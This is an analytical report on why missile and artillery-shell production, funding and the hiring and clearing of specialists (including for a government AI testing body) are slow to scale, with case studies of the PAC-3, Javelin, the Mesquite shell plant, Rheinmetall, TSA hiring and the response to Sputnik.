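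The Pentagon kept signing contracts even though it had only stopgap funding. On 1 October, the first day of the fiscal year, it awarded Raytheon $24.4 billion for SM-6 missiles (Stone, 2026, *US Navy awards RTX’s Raytheon $24.4B for SM-6 missiles amid stockpile concerns*). If Congress doesn't fund the later years of such deals, the government may owe the companies compensation. The White House warned that the Tomahawk cruise missile contract alone could bring a charge of up to $4.4 billion if it had no funding by June 2027 (Rosenberg, 2026, *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*).

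IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Warns US Taxpayers Could Owe Lockheed Martin and RTX* reports that the administration estimates shortfalls and termination costs across the missile programmes at more than $10 billion. The debts are unconfirmed because the two sides have not completed the agreements, and the administration has an obvious interest in quoting a large number. Todd Harrison, a defence budget specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, questioned whether the warning was accurate or just posturing.

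The frameworks seem to have had some effect before the money came. CSIS found that the listed companies that had signed them spent 31 per cent more on buildings and equipment in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Some of that spending is unrelated to missiles, since RTX, Boeing and Honeywell also have large civilian businesses.

### Stopgap budgets, expiring money and one-year orders

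When Congress misses the 1 October deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps most spending at the previous year's level. Under a stopgap, the Pentagon can't start new programmes or raise production rates unless Congress writes in an exception, called an anomaly. This does little harm to a programme continuing at the same rate, but it can block a large increase, and the Pentagon wanted to buy more than nine times as many PAC-3 MSE interceptors as it had requested the year before. A stopgap also doesn't repeat money that came through reconciliation.

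The stopgap in force in early December was due to expire on the 11th. The White House had asked for the next one to include exceptions for 22 Pentagon programmes. Blueconomy's *Missili, sottomarini e Golden Dome*, an Italian account of the list, names the PAC-3 among them and relays the warning that the Pentagon would have to renegotiate contracts without the exceptions. According to the law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), the request assumed a stopgap lasting until 31 March 2027, halfway through the fiscal year. Harrison thought Congress was unlikely to include the missile money. Representative Joe Courtney, a Democrat, was more optimistic about exceptions in general. In Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*, he expected some for "urgent issues".

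A shutdown, when there is neither a budget nor a continuing resolution, is worse. During the autumn 2025 shutdown, the Pentagon sent civilian staff home and paid the troops with unspent shipbuilding and research money. Forecast International's *After the Shutdown* (2025) reports that the lack of funding had begun to affect contract awards.

Approved money can also lapse if officials don't obligate it, meaning commit it to a contract or other legal obligation, before a deadline. A reconciliation act of July 2025 gave the Pentagon about $157 billion to obligate by the end of fiscal 2029. Newsroom America, relaying Breaking Defense, reported that the department had obligated $142 billion before fiscal 2027 began, and that the rest was exposed to an automatic cut of 8.3 per cent. If both figures describe the same funds, about $15 billion was left and the cut would take a little over $1 billion.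 The political damage may be greater, since Democratic senators cited unspent reconciliation money when they questioned the June supplemental request.

One-year orders cause a different problem, because a company can't recover the cost of a factory in a year. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at CSIS, told Federal News Network that companies fear building facilities only for the contracts to "dry up" two years later. Some invented numbers show why. A new production line costs $300 million and earns $100 million in each year that it has orders. The first year's order is certain, and after each year the company sees a 70 per cent chance of another. Over five years it can expect to earn

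100 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴) ≈ $277 million,

which is less than the line costs. A firm five-year order would bring in $500 million, and the company would build. The government pays for that certainty by giving up the freedom to change its mind cheaply.

### Are procurement rules the main obstacle?

Many people who want to reform defence buying think that rules and requirements cause most of the delay. *Keeping Score on Procurement Reform* blames the defence industry's separation from the commercial economy for unnecessary requirements, billions in waste and major programmes that take well over a decade. Congress has some sympathy with this view. *National Defense Authorization Act for FY 2026 Emphasizes Reforms, Speed, and Efficiencies* (Berger, Vera and Johnson, 2026) describes the act that the president signed on 18 December 2025, which contained major reforms meant to speed up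 purchasing. GAO's findings also lend the view some support, since the median time to award a large contract grew by 70 days in three years and Pentagon officials were not regularly monitoring award times across the department.

The record since 2022 suggests that the longer delays come after contracts are signed. The Stinger order and the Mesquite factory both had contracts before the end of 2022 and then went years without accepted output. CSIS gives manufacturing lead times of 25 to 51 months for advanced missiles such as the PAC-3 MSE, THAAD and Tomahawk. Adding GAO's median of about eight months for a large award brings the wait from solicitation to first delivery to about 33 to 59 months. At least three-quarters of that wait would remain even if there were no award process.

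Cancian also thinks production capacity is the constraint on rebuilding missile stocks, and expects rebuilding to take one to five years, depending on the missile. His interviewer suggested there was "plenty of money", counting what the administration planned for 2027. That money has not arrived, so the budget could still become the bottleneck for the PAC-3 MSE, even though the contracts are in place.

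The reformers have a better case when the government is choosing what to buy. Their examples of decade-long delays mostly concern new weapons, where the government's requirements shape the design and therefore how hard the weapon is to make. The Pentagon expects the first Tomahawk delivery 34 months after a contract. In May 2026 it signed a framework agreement for a cheaper ground-launched cruise missile from Anduril, a newer defence company, and expects the first 1,000 during 2027, at most 19 months later. Both timelines are forecasts, and Anduril has yet to show that it can build missiles at that rate. If it does, most of the time saved will have come from asking for a simpler missile.

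## Expanding production: missiles and artillery shells since 2022

The company whose name is on a missile assembles it, but subcontractors make the motor, the seeker that finds the target, the fuze and the circuit boards, and those subcontractors have suppliers of their own. A new contract leads to orders all the way down this chain. Output can't rise until the slowest supplier catches up, and the Pentagon may not know which supplier that is.

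### Why output lags orders

After the Proud Saber exercise of 1982, a six-month production surge looked almost worthless. Some of the obstacles responsible have since grown worse. According to Loidolt, defence companies merged after the Cold War and shed the capacity they no longer needed.

Munitions production relied heavily on single suppliers even before the war. Loidolt cites a study from the 2010s of 35 important munitions, in which 98 per cent of the critical components from lower-tier suppliers had only one source. If one of these suppliers cannot deliver, every production line that uses its part stops.

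Solid rocket motors, which propel most missiles, caused trouble for all four of the missiles that Loidolt studied. They have few civilian buyers, so their makers grow and shrink with Pentagon orders. By one estimate, 1,000 lower-tier firms supply the materials and parts. Adding another motor maker is slow because its motors must pass tests before they can go into a missile. Großwald's *European Ammunition and Energetics Capacity* (2026), a running ledger of arms production, reports that in August 2026 the Pentagon signed framework agreements to make Northrop Grumman a second source of motors for the PAC-3 MSE interceptor, which until then had relied on L3Harris alone. Small parts can cause as much trouble as large ones. Each PAC-3 MSE has 180 tiny motors that steer it in the last moments of flight, so raising output from 600 to 2,000 interceptors a year means making 360,000 of these motors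 a year instead of 108,000.

Some missile parts are no longer made, because a missile can stay in service for forty years and the commercial chips inside it go out of production much sooner. When a chip maker announces that it will stop making a chip, the missile's managers can buy enough to last for the rest of the programme, but this is expensive and does not work for parts that deteriorate in storage. Otherwise they have to redesign the missile around a new part and test the result. A programme that puts off this work in peacetime has to do it during the crisis, before the first new missile can leave the factory.

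Factories also need tools and test equipment that take a long time to build and cost money to maintain while idle. Workers still do some assembly by hand, and few people have the skills. *The Pentagon Needs a Playbook for Munitions Surge Production* (Loidolt, 2026) suggests that skilled labour may take longer to obtain than any other input.

The last step is qualification. A buyer usually checks the first items off a new production line against the specification, in what the Army calls a first article test. It may then test every later batch, or lot, before accepting it.

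Most of these weaknesses persist because of how governments buy munitions. Munitions are easy to cut when another programme needs money, so orders come in bursts, and companies keep few spare machines or workers between orders. Officials can't easily see the damage because parts of the supply chain lie abroad, and the Pentagon has to commission special studies to find out who supplies whom.

### Four missiles compared

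In September 2024 the Pentagon published a list of munitions whose production had risen since the invasion, alongside the $5.3 billion it had invested in domestic capacity, implying that the money had worked. Loidolt pointed out that such a list omits weapons whose production did not rise, and that some of those had also received emergency money.

Loidolt's comparison includes failures. He chose four guided weapons that the United States had given Ukraine before 2024 and that officials or manufacturers had said they wanted to produce faster. The Army manages all four, so differences between the services cannot explain the results. Loidolt used Army budget documents to compare purchases with production rates from 2002 to 2024.

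| | Stinger | Javelin | GMLRS | PAC-3 MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile | shoulder-fired anti-tank missile | guided rocket with a range of about 70 km | interceptor for the Patriot system |
| First fielded, fired or delivered | 1981 | 1996 | 2005 | 2015 |
| Purchases before the war | none by the US for 18 years | barely enough to keep the line open | over 26,000 in 2017–21 | over 1,000 in 2015–21 |
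| Change in production, 2022–24 | stalled, with no deliveries from the 2022 order | up 14% | up 40% | up more than 100% |

Loidolt gives the GMLRS production rate in 2024 as 14,000 a month, but this is almost certainly the annual rate. A monthly rate of 14,000 would mean 168,000 rockets a year, but the Army and foreign customers together bought about 26,000 in the five years before the war. The 40 per cent increase is the same whether the rate is monthly or annual.

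The Stinger had the least active production line. American stocks were full, and the Army was extending the life of old missiles while it looked for a replacement. Production for foreign orders had stopped and restarted seven times, but the foreign customer had supplied many of the rare parts itself, so these restarts did little to keep the manufacturer's suppliers in business. When the Army placed its order in May 2022, some seeker parts were no longer sold, so the manufacturer had to redesign the seeker. Most of the people who knew how to assemble the missile had retired. Officials at first thought production could resume in 2023, but the first deliveries came about three years after that.

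In 2022, the Javelin production line needed combined orders from the Army, the other services and foreign governments to reach its minimum sustaining rate, the lowest output at which a line can keep going. The United States gave away about a third of its Javelins early in the war, and the manufacturer aimed to double production. The Army bought more than 2,000 missiles in May 2022 and 1,800 more in September, then signed a three-year deal worth up to $7 billion in 2023. The motor maker couldn't keep up, and the assembly plant was short of workers, tools and test equipment. After the invasion, the Army lowered its figure for the highest rate the existing facilities could reach.

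Managers of the GMLRS programme had used peacetime orders to solve problems early. They had bought a lifetime supply of the special chips in the guidance set and listed other parts that were going out of production. By 2021 the manufacturer was building up a second motor supplier. Motors still ran short during the war, and at the end of 2023 the Army had to update the guidance set again and restart production of the rocket containers. But the GMLRS managers, unlike those of the Stinger programme, had known about many of these problems in advance.

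PAC-3 MSE is the most complicated of the four, and its production grew the most. Its managers scheduled redesigns in advance to replace ageing parts, and they considered the risk of obsolescence when choosing components. The manufacturer began expanding its factory in 2019 and finished in late 2022, when Ukraine urgently needed interceptors. Before the invasion, it had planned to reach 500 missiles a year, and it later reached 550, sooner than expected. Most of the apparent wartime surge therefore came from an expansion that was already under way before the invasion.

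Loidolt concludes that prewar purchases and investment explain why production grew for some weapons and stagnated for others. He argues that emergency contracts and money can't explain this, because the weapons whose production stagnated had them too.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

Loidolt has only four cases, and he acknowledges that he did not choose them at random and that they are not perfectly comparable. The age of the designs could also explain his results, since the newer the missile, the more its production grew, without exception. Older designs contain more parts that nobody makes any more, so the Stinger might have struggled even if the Army had kept buying it. Steady purchases probably help because they pay for someone to replace those parts. If so, both explanations are partly right, but four missiles are too few to separate them.

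The Pentagon also reported spending far more emergency money on the PAC-3 MSE, with $755 million in Ukraine-related funds compared with $78 million for Javelin's industrial base. The figures may not cover the same things, so the true gap could be smaller. The timing is stronger evidence for Loidolt's view. The PAC-3 expansion began three years before the invasion, so no wartime appropriation could have caused it.

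The study also stops in 2024, which is early to judge a factory-building programme. The PAC-3 factory expansion took about three years, so a similar expansion begun in mid-2022 would still have been unfinished. Loidolt says in his 2026 article that the full results of the wartime spending are yet to come. His finding is best read as a claim about the first two years after a shock, when output depended on decisions that governments could no longer change.

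### What a warm line buys

Keeping a production line running avoids a restart like the Stinger's, which took about four years, but it doesn't guarantee that output can grow. Javelin's line was already running, yet its output rose only 14 per cent, because suppliers to a line that runs at its minimum rate tend to be sized for that rate. The GMLRS and PAC-3 lines were busier and had received recent investment, and their managers knew where the next shortage was likely to be. Whether a line's weakest supplier could double its output matters more to a planner than whether the line is running.

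Loidolt wants the Pentagon to treat continuous production of selected munitions as a permanent cost of readiness. He would use foreign orders to fill gaps in American demand, include options in contracts to speed up production, and require both the main manufacturer and its subcontractors to report how much more they could make. He also proposes exercises in which a factory makes a munition or component at a faster rate, instead of officials discussing how it might. Such an exercise could have exposed the Stinger's missing seeker parts years before anyone needed them.

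He thinks it is particularly important to buy slow-to-arrive parts before the missiles that use them are ordered. Congress would have to give new permission for this. The stock has to last as long as replacement parts take to arrive. Suppose a missile's slowest part takes 24 months to arrive and assembly takes another 6. Without a stock, the first extra missile is finished in month 30. With enough parts for a year of extra production, extra missiles are finished from month 6 to month 18, and then none until month 30, when the first missiles built from newly ordered parts are ready. Closing that gap takes enough parts for 24 months of extra production.

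A stock like that ties up money and may become obsolete before it is used. Loidolt accepts that such measures would look wasteful if no crisis came, and compares them to insurance.

### American artillery shells

A standard 155-millimetre shell contains no seeker, guidance chips or rocket motor, so it is a useful check on the missile cases. The inspector general's report of July 2026, which Altman quotes, puts output at 14,000 a month before the expansion and 36,000 in March 2026. Output therefore grew by 157 per cent, much more than for Javelin or GMLRS, but was still only slightly more than a third of the 100,000 a month due by October 2025.

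Breaking Defense gives the report's figures for each plant that makes the metal bodies:

| Plant | Planned bodies a month | In March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

Mesquite accounts for 30,000 of the 55,000 shortfall in shell bodies, and Scranton, which has had less attention, accounts for another 20,000. Scranton's buildings are more than a century old, and its equipment upgrades have gone badly. The plants were also making about 10,000 more bodies a month than the Army was turning into finished shells. Either loading and assembly were also holding production back that month, or the two counts measure different things.

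The shortfall matters because the inspector general counted more than 3.6 million shells donated, sold or fired in training and testing since the war began. At 36,000 a month, replacing them would take 100 months, even if nobody fired or sold another shell. At 100,000 a month, it would take 36 months.

### Why Mesquite's shortcut failed

In 2022 General Dynamics was the only company making these shell bodies in the United States. According to ProPublica, it offered the Army a newer method instead of copying the one used in Scranton, where giant presses forge hot steel into shape. Repkon, a Turkish maker of metal-forming machinery, had a production line available that added a step called flow-forming, in which a machine spins the steel while squeezing and rolling it into a longer, thinner shape. The same equipment could make shells of several sizes, and buying it avoided the wait for conventional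 machines.

Repkon's line was for the M107, a shell that Peck dates to 1958. The Army wanted the M795, which is slightly longer and heavier and uses a different steel. Four former officials of the Army and General Dynamics told ProPublica that the equipment had never made the M795. Repkon said that other countries were using its machines to make the M107, but it wouldn't let the Americans see those lines running, citing its customers' privacy. The Army and General Dynamics sent people to Turkey, but they never saw a complete line running.

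The Army signed anyway, and ordered three production lines instead of the one General Dynamics had proposed. It didn't first require proof that the process could make an M795 body to specification. The Army told ProPublica that formal testing could not take place until the machinery was fully installed. That is true of testing the whole line, but Repkon could presumably have formed some M795 steel on a single machine in Turkey, and a bad result would have delayed the project by only weeks.

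General Dynamics missed its first-article test in April 2024, the month before the opening ceremony. It then missed the deadlines for completing the first line that November and the second in April 2025, and missed another first-article test that June. Former workers described robots that caught fire or dropped blocks of steel, presses that had to be hit with a sledgehammer, and a flow-forming machine that often cracked the steel it was supposed to stretch. In August 2025, after eight missed deadlines, the Army halted work on two of the three lines.

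General Dynamics says ProPublica's account mischaracterises what happened, and told the inspector general that it had met or exceeded requirements. The former head of its munitions business still thinks the Turkish equipment was a good choice and the fastest available.

It may well have been a reasonable gamble at the start. Whether a shortcut is worth trying depends on its chance of success and on how soon a failure becomes obvious. Suppose conventional machinery takes *C* months to produce acceptable shells and the shortcut takes *S* months if it works. If it doesn't, the buyer finds out after *T* months and has to start again with conventional machinery. The shortcut is faster on average only if its chance of success is greater than

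*T* / (*T* + *C* − *S*).

Suppose conventional machinery takes 30 months and the shortcut takes 18, and the buyer switches to conventional machinery if the shortcut fails. If a trial exposes a failure after 3 months, the shortcut is worth trying when its chance of success is above 3/15, or 20 per cent. If the buyer takes 33 months to find out, the time between the Mesquite contract and the order to stop work, the chance must be above 33/45, or 73 per cent. The Army accepted a plan that its own officials called high-risk under arrangements that made sense only for a fairly safe one.

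Ordering conventional machinery at the same time would have limited the loss to money. The 2020 vaccine programme spread its risk this way by backing several kinds of vaccine. Buying three copies of the same unproven production line did not spread the risk, because a flaw in the process would stop all three.

The conventional method might have been late too. Scranton was using machinery and techniques that date back to the Korean War and still reached less than half its target. The Army's riskier choice is also easier to criticize in hindsight. But General Dynamics is now replacing most of the Turkish equipment with conventional machines like Scranton's, so the Army is getting the slower option several years later than if it had chosen it in 2022.

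Having only one American supplier made it harder for the Army to end the contract. A former official told ProPublica that ending it for default would have meant years in court. The government paid General Dynamics another $26.3 million in December 2025 for the two lines on which it had halted work. The Army says it will recover money through discounts on future orders, which requires it to keep ordering from the same company.

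Public statements were a poor guide to delays in the shell programme. In September 2024 the Army's acquisition chief told reporters that any delays amounted to weeks. A month later an Army contracting officer sent General Dynamics a letter of concern about its Mesquite plant. By July 2026 the inspector general expected no deliveries before September, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site. General Dynamics has since told investors to expect production in 2027.

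### Europe's shells

Europe started from a similar position. The European Court of Auditors puts EU production in 2022 at 300,000 to 400,000 shells a year, when Ukraine was firing 6,000 to 8,000 a day. A year of that output would have lasted Ukraine five to ten weeks. EU governments promised Ukraine a million rounds and delivered them eight months late.

Capacity forecasts have risen much faster than confirmed deliveries. In early 2024 the European Commission predicted that European factories would be able to make two million shells a year by the end of 2025. Großwald's ledger for November 2026 shows deliveries far below the announced capacities. Individual plants show why the announced totals are hard to trust. Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker, began building a factory in Lithuania in November 2025, meant to make 100,000 shells a year by 2027. The environmental assessment that Lithuania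 approved eleven months later covers a plant making up to 75,000. In Romania, Falcon Defence said it would raise output from 5,000 to 30,000 shells a month by the middle of 2026, but as of October no published figure confirmed this.

Ukraine has received more shells through purchases of existing ammunition than from any single new factory. A Czech-led initiative, which uses donors' pooled money to buy ammunition worldwide, delivered 1.8 million rounds in 2025. By May 2026 it had contracts for about a million rounds that year, 44 per cent fewer than it delivered in 2025.

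According to Großwald, Europe's tightest constraint is explosives and propellant, because capacity to forge shell bodies is growing faster than capacity to fill them. Few plants in NATO countries make TNT in large quantities. The largest European one that Großwald describes, at Bydgoszcz in Poland, makes about 10,000 tonnes a year and also supplies the American military. Its owner is studying a possible British plant that would make about 2,000 tonnes a year. In July 2026 Britain paid 22 companies to study sites for at least six factories making explosives and related materials, and wanted construction to start by the end of the year. By early November it had not announced a site. Such plants need environmental permits and wide safety distances. They also need concentrated nitric acid and other chemicals, which Britain's shrinking chemical industry may struggle to supply.

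Rheinmetall's new shell factory at Unterlüß in northern Germany is the best European counterpart to Mesquite. Its construction, celebrated for its speed, took 15 months, and the plant opened on 27 August 2025, according to UNN's *The new Rheinmetall plant has already delivered tens of thousands*. It delivered nothing until 14 July 2026, when the first shells left for Ukraine, more than ten months after the opening and at least 25 months after building began. This is still a much better result than Mesquite's, and Rheinmetall's years of experience making such shells probably helped.

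Rheinmetall's published numbers for 155-millimetre shells describe several different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1.5 million a year | the company's former capacity target, first for 2027 and later for 2030 |
| 1.0–1.1 million a year | the capacity it now plans to build |
| 350,000 a year | planned capacity at Unterlüß in 2027 |
| 140,000 | planned production at Unterlüß in 2026 |
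| about 80,000 | shells at Unterlüß in November 2026 that it could not yet sell |
| somewhat over 10,000 | the first consignment from Unterlüß to Ukraine |

In April 2026 Rheinmetall's chief executive, Armin Papperger, told journalists that the company had raised artillery shell production from 70,000 to 1.1 million and that Germany had overtaken the United States in ammunition production, according to LB.ua's *Глава Rheinmetall заявив що Німеччина обійшла США за обсягами виробництва боєприпасів* (2026). Seven months later he described roughly the same number as capacity that Rheinmetall planned to build. The April figure must therefore have been for capacity, some of which had probably not been built yet. Großwald found only one published figure for the company's large-calibre deliveries, the July consignment.

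In its announcement of 4 November, *Anpassung der Gesamtjahreserwartung aufgrund wahrscheinlicher Verzögerungen bei der Beauftragung für das Boxer-Projekt* (2026), Rheinmetall attributed a weaker year to a late order for armoured vehicles and a delay in the acceptance of artillery ammunition. The company cut its sales forecast from €13.7–14.2 billion to €13.2 billion, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *Rheinmetall senkt Jahresprognose wegen Verzögerungen bei Aufträgen* (2026).

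Customer testing has delayed at least €100 million of sales of shells that Rheinmetall had already made, mostly for one customer. MarketBeat's *What Rheinmetall (RHM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* reports the finance chief's explanation that customers must test each lot separately and can do so only when firing ranges and their own staff are free. The tests have become more demanding because Rheinmetall is using new factories and suppliers, so the customer can no longer assume that a shell matches the ones it already knows.

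The figure of 80,000 unsold rounds comes from MarketBeat's *Rheinmetall Cuts 2030 Revenue Target as Project Delays and Naval Cancellation Bite*, an automated report of Papperger's remarks to investors later that month. The figure is uncertain because the same report gives an order backlog of €18 billion, while others give €78 billion. If it is correct, more than half of the year's planned output at Unterlüß was waiting for a pilot lot to pass its tests. A government in that position would get more shells by adding test-range time and inspectors than by adding another production line.

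On 27 November Rheinmetall lowered its 2030 sales target from about €45 billion to between €33 billion and €37 billion. Anews' *Germanys Rheinmetall cuts 2030 sales target after defense project setbacks* (2026) lists the slow acceptance tests and an explosion at the company's plant in Murcia, Spain, among the reasons for caution. A cancelled frigate programme and the late vehicle order also contributed. The smaller shell target partly reflects a change of product. Papperger now expects about 90 per cent of the rounds to be long-range, up from half, and long-range rounds sell for more. The company can also do without another plant for powder, one of the scarcest inputs in Europe.

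## Hiring, training and clearing specialists

Some of Rheinmetall's finished shells went unsold because its customers could test them only when their own staff were free. An AI testing body depends on staff even more, since most of what it produces is expert judgement. Once it has approval for a post, it has to advertise the job, choose someone, make an offer, check the person's background, and train and supervise them until they can work alone. Governments publish figures on how long it takes to get someone to their first day at work, but rarely on how long a new hire takes to become useful.

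### From an approved post to a first day

Most American civil servants work in the competitive service, where the public can apply and agencies must choose on merit. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) lists the steps. The agency analyses the job to decide which skills it requires, then advertises the post. Once applications close, personnel staff rule out anyone ineligible or unqualified and rank the rest. The manager interviews people from the top group and makes an offer. The agency can reuse an old job analysis for a familiar post, but it has to write a new one for a kind of job it has never had, as AI testing would be in most agencies.

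The US Office of Personnel Management measures time to hire from when an agency validates a manager's request to the recruit's first day, according to its *Time-to-Hire data*. The government-wide average was 101 days in fiscal 2024, according to MeriTalk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) splits this into 55 days from the request to an accepted offer and 46 more before the person starts. Almost half the wait comes after the candidate accepts, when a good candidate can still take another job.

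In May 2025 the Trump administration told agencies to hire in under 80 days and to test applicants' skills properly. Until then, by the Federation of American Scientists' count, 90 per cent of open job announcements had relied on applicants' self-ratings and a résumé check by personnel staff. Self-ratings and résumé checks are a poor way to find out whether someone can design a test for a dangerous AI ability.

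Better selection can take longer. *Time to Hire* (2026), by the inspector general of GAO, the federal audit agency, found that GAO took about 103 days to fill its most important types of job in fiscal 2024. For IT managers the figure was 105.4 days, compared with 94.6 on OPM's public dashboard, according to FedScoop's *IT hiring at GAO lags watchdog’s own timeframes, OIG finds*. GAO's personnel office attributed the delay to interview panels that include subject experts and to occasional extra rounds. An extra 11 days seems reasonable if it allows experts to assess the candidates.

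Some agencies now report much shorter hiring times. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported an average of 48 days in a March 2026 workforce summary, but it used a new measure that may start or end at different points in the hiring process. Other governments can be slower. In Canada, external hiring processes took an average of 242 days in 2025–26, against a target of 167, according to HeadTopics' *Federal Hiring Slumps as PSC Reports Delays and Fraud Risks*.

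These averages cover only posts that an agency is allowed to fill. A federal hiring freeze began on 20 January 2025, and the president extended it twice, to mid-October. The Congressional Research Service notes that national security staff were exempt. An order issued on the day the freeze was due to end required a committee in each agency to approve every vacancy. A candidate for a frozen post would have waited about nine months before the official count of hiring time began.

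### Security clearance

Specialists who test whether AI models could help someone make or use weapons, or who protect the models from foreign spies, may need a security clearance to see classified information. Getting one has three stages. First, the applicant fills in forms and gives fingerprints. Investigators then check records and talk to people who know the applicant. Finally, in a stage called adjudication, an official decides whether to trust the applicant.

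The main official figures come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* by the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across the US government. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reports separate figures for defence contractors.

| Measure, in days | Secret level | Top Secret level |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary decision that lets someone start work, April–June 2026 | 11 | 24 |
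| Whole process, fastest 90% of cases, January–March 2026 | 85 | 148 |
| Official target for the whole process | 40 | 75 |
| Whole process for contractors, all cases, 2026 | 197 | 243 |

The contractor figures look much worse partly because they include the slowest tenth of cases. Between April and June 2026, Top Secret-level investigations averaged 67 days for the fastest 90 per cent and 82 days for all cases. The council now reports both numbers.

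The longest stage in clearing a contractor is adjudication, when the government decides whether to grant the clearance. A Top Secret case takes 20 days for paperwork, 97 for investigation and 126 for adjudication. If a government responded to a shock by hiring only investigators, adjudication would remain as slow as before, and the queue for it might grow.

Older official figures on clearance times are less reliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) examined data from seven agencies and found that 86 per cent of the timeliness figures were inaccurate, a third of them by at least 20 per cent. Most of the errors came from one faulty calculation method, which affected 95 per cent of clearances across the government. As a result, much of what officials told Congress and the public between 2020 and 2024 understated how long clearances took. The agency responsible said it had corrected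 the method for data from fiscal 2025 onwards.

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* estimates that about 80 per cent of people start work after a preliminary decision, before receiving full clearance, though only about half of agencies supplied data. An AI tester could start on unclassified work this way, but would generally have to wait for full clearance to handle top-secret material. Hiring takes 55 days and vetting 148, so if vetting begins when the candidate accepts the offer, a typical recruit can start top-secret work after about 203 days, or nearly seven months.

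A security shock would probably lengthen the queue for clearances, because many agencies and companies would want them at once. The number of unfinished investigations fell to about 98,000 in January 2026, then rose to 121,000 or 152,000 by the summer; the council's two documents give different figures. Incomplete forms cause avoidable delays. Investigators sent back 2.9 per cent of cases between April and June, and each took an average of 12.5 days to fix.

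Recruiting someone who already has a clearance is much faster. Within the Pentagon, officials take about two days to accept an existing clearance. But the recruit has to come from another organisation that needs cleared people, so the government as a whole gains nothing unless that organisation can spare the recruit.

Britain measures vetting by the share of cases that finish within a target time. When the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, examined the central vetting service in January 2023, the service had been missing its targets of 25 days for a Security Check and 95 days for Developed Vetting, the closest equivalent to a Top Secret clearance. These figures are targets rather than averages, so they can't show which country is faster.

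### Airport screeners, 2001–02

The best-known case of fast government hiring came after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On 19 November President George W. Bush signed a law that created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it one year to replace private airport screeners with federal employees. The agency met the deadline with more than 40,000 passenger screeners at over 400 airports. By the spring of 2003 it had about 55,600 screeners for passengers and baggage.

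The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) paid heavily to hire quickly. It contracted the company NCS Pearson to recruit and assess applicants, and the contract grew from $104 million to about $741 million in less than a year. Part of the increase came from assessing applicants at hotels and similar sites instead of the company's own centres. Pentagon auditors later questioned about $300 million of the spending.

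TSA also put screeners to work before it had finished checking their backgrounds. In mid-2003 thousands of checks were still incomplete, and the agency had dismissed more than 1,200 screeners after finding problems. The preliminary decisions of 2026 also allow people to start work before they are fully cleared. The risk depends on what they have access to in the meantime, and a screener at a checkpoint could do harm from the first day.

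This case shows that a government can hire tens of thousands of people in a year, but it is a poor guide to hiring experts. The law required only 40 hours of classroom teaching and 60 hours of training on the job. Screeners needed no university degree, and every checkpoint followed much the same procedure. Well over a million people applied, so the agency could replace any recruit who failed. Far fewer people can design a test that reveals whether an AI model could help make a biological weapon, and AI companies want to hire the same people. The work also changes with each new model, so a fixed course would soon be out of date.

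Air traffic control is a better comparison because many people want the job but training takes years. AVweb's *FAA Reports Record Controller Trainee Hiring* reports that more than 12,000 qualified people applied in the first 24 hours of an American recruitment campaign. The Federal Aviation Administration hired a record 2,235 trainees in fiscal 2026, and more than 1,300 graduated from its academy. Graduates must then train at the facility where they will work, and full certification can take more than two years. In April the agency had about 11,000 controllers, and its target was 12,563 fully certified ones. The record hiring therefore won't close the gap until about 2028, and only if enough trainees pass.

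### Training new experts after Sputnik

If there are too few experts to hire, a government can pay to train more. The United States tried this after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. President Dwight Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act eleven months later, on 2 September 1958. Among other things, the act funded student loans and science, mathematics and language teaching. It also created graduate fellowships lasting up to three years, with 1,000 in the first year and 1,500 in each of the next three years.

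The first fellows began in the autumn of 1959, so few could have finished a doctorate before 1962, almost five years after Sputnik. The National Science Foundation's count of American doctorates in all subjects shows a slow start followed by rapid growth:

| Year | Doctorates |
|---|---|
| 1958 | about 8,800 |
| 1960 | about 9,700 |
| 1962 | about 11,500 |
| 1965 | about 16,300 |
| 1970 | about 29,500 |

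The annual number took eight years to double. The act can't account for all of the growth, because the government was also spending much more on university research and the space programme. It can account for very little of the rise before 1962, because its own fellows were still studying.

A country that wanted more AI specialists after a shock would face a similar delay if it relied on new doctorates. It could get some specialists sooner by retraining people with related skills, such as computer security researchers or biologists, who would need months of training rather than years. Doctoral programs still matter if the need is likely to last, because the number of students who start now limits hiring five years later.

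### Drives to hire technologists since 2023

The Biden administration's AI "talent surge" began in October 2023 and brought in around 250 people over the next year, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. FedWeek reports an official claim of 500 technologists, but that figure is for a wider drive that included cybersecurity and other technology jobs. Both numbers are small for a federal workforce of more than two million.

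More than 300,000 people left the federal government during the cuts of 2025, according to WTOP's *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year* (2026). FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* puts the loss in IT roles alone at more than 16,500. The administration also closed 18F, a team that built software for other agencies, and turned the US Digital Service into the office that led the cuts.

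Hiring replacements did not restore the lost experience. The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit, matched 20,557 people who had taken a resignation offer with later recruits in the same kind of job in the same part of an agency. MeriTalk's *Agencies Rehired for Over 20K Roles After Deferred Resignations, Analysis Finds* reports that the replacements started 1.4 pay grades lower on average, and that about 63 per cent had never worked for the federal government. Former staff could return and would need the least training, but The Straits Times' *A year after DOGE, Trump administration is quietly hiring again* cites a union official who said they would have to start again on probation, which makes returning unattractive.

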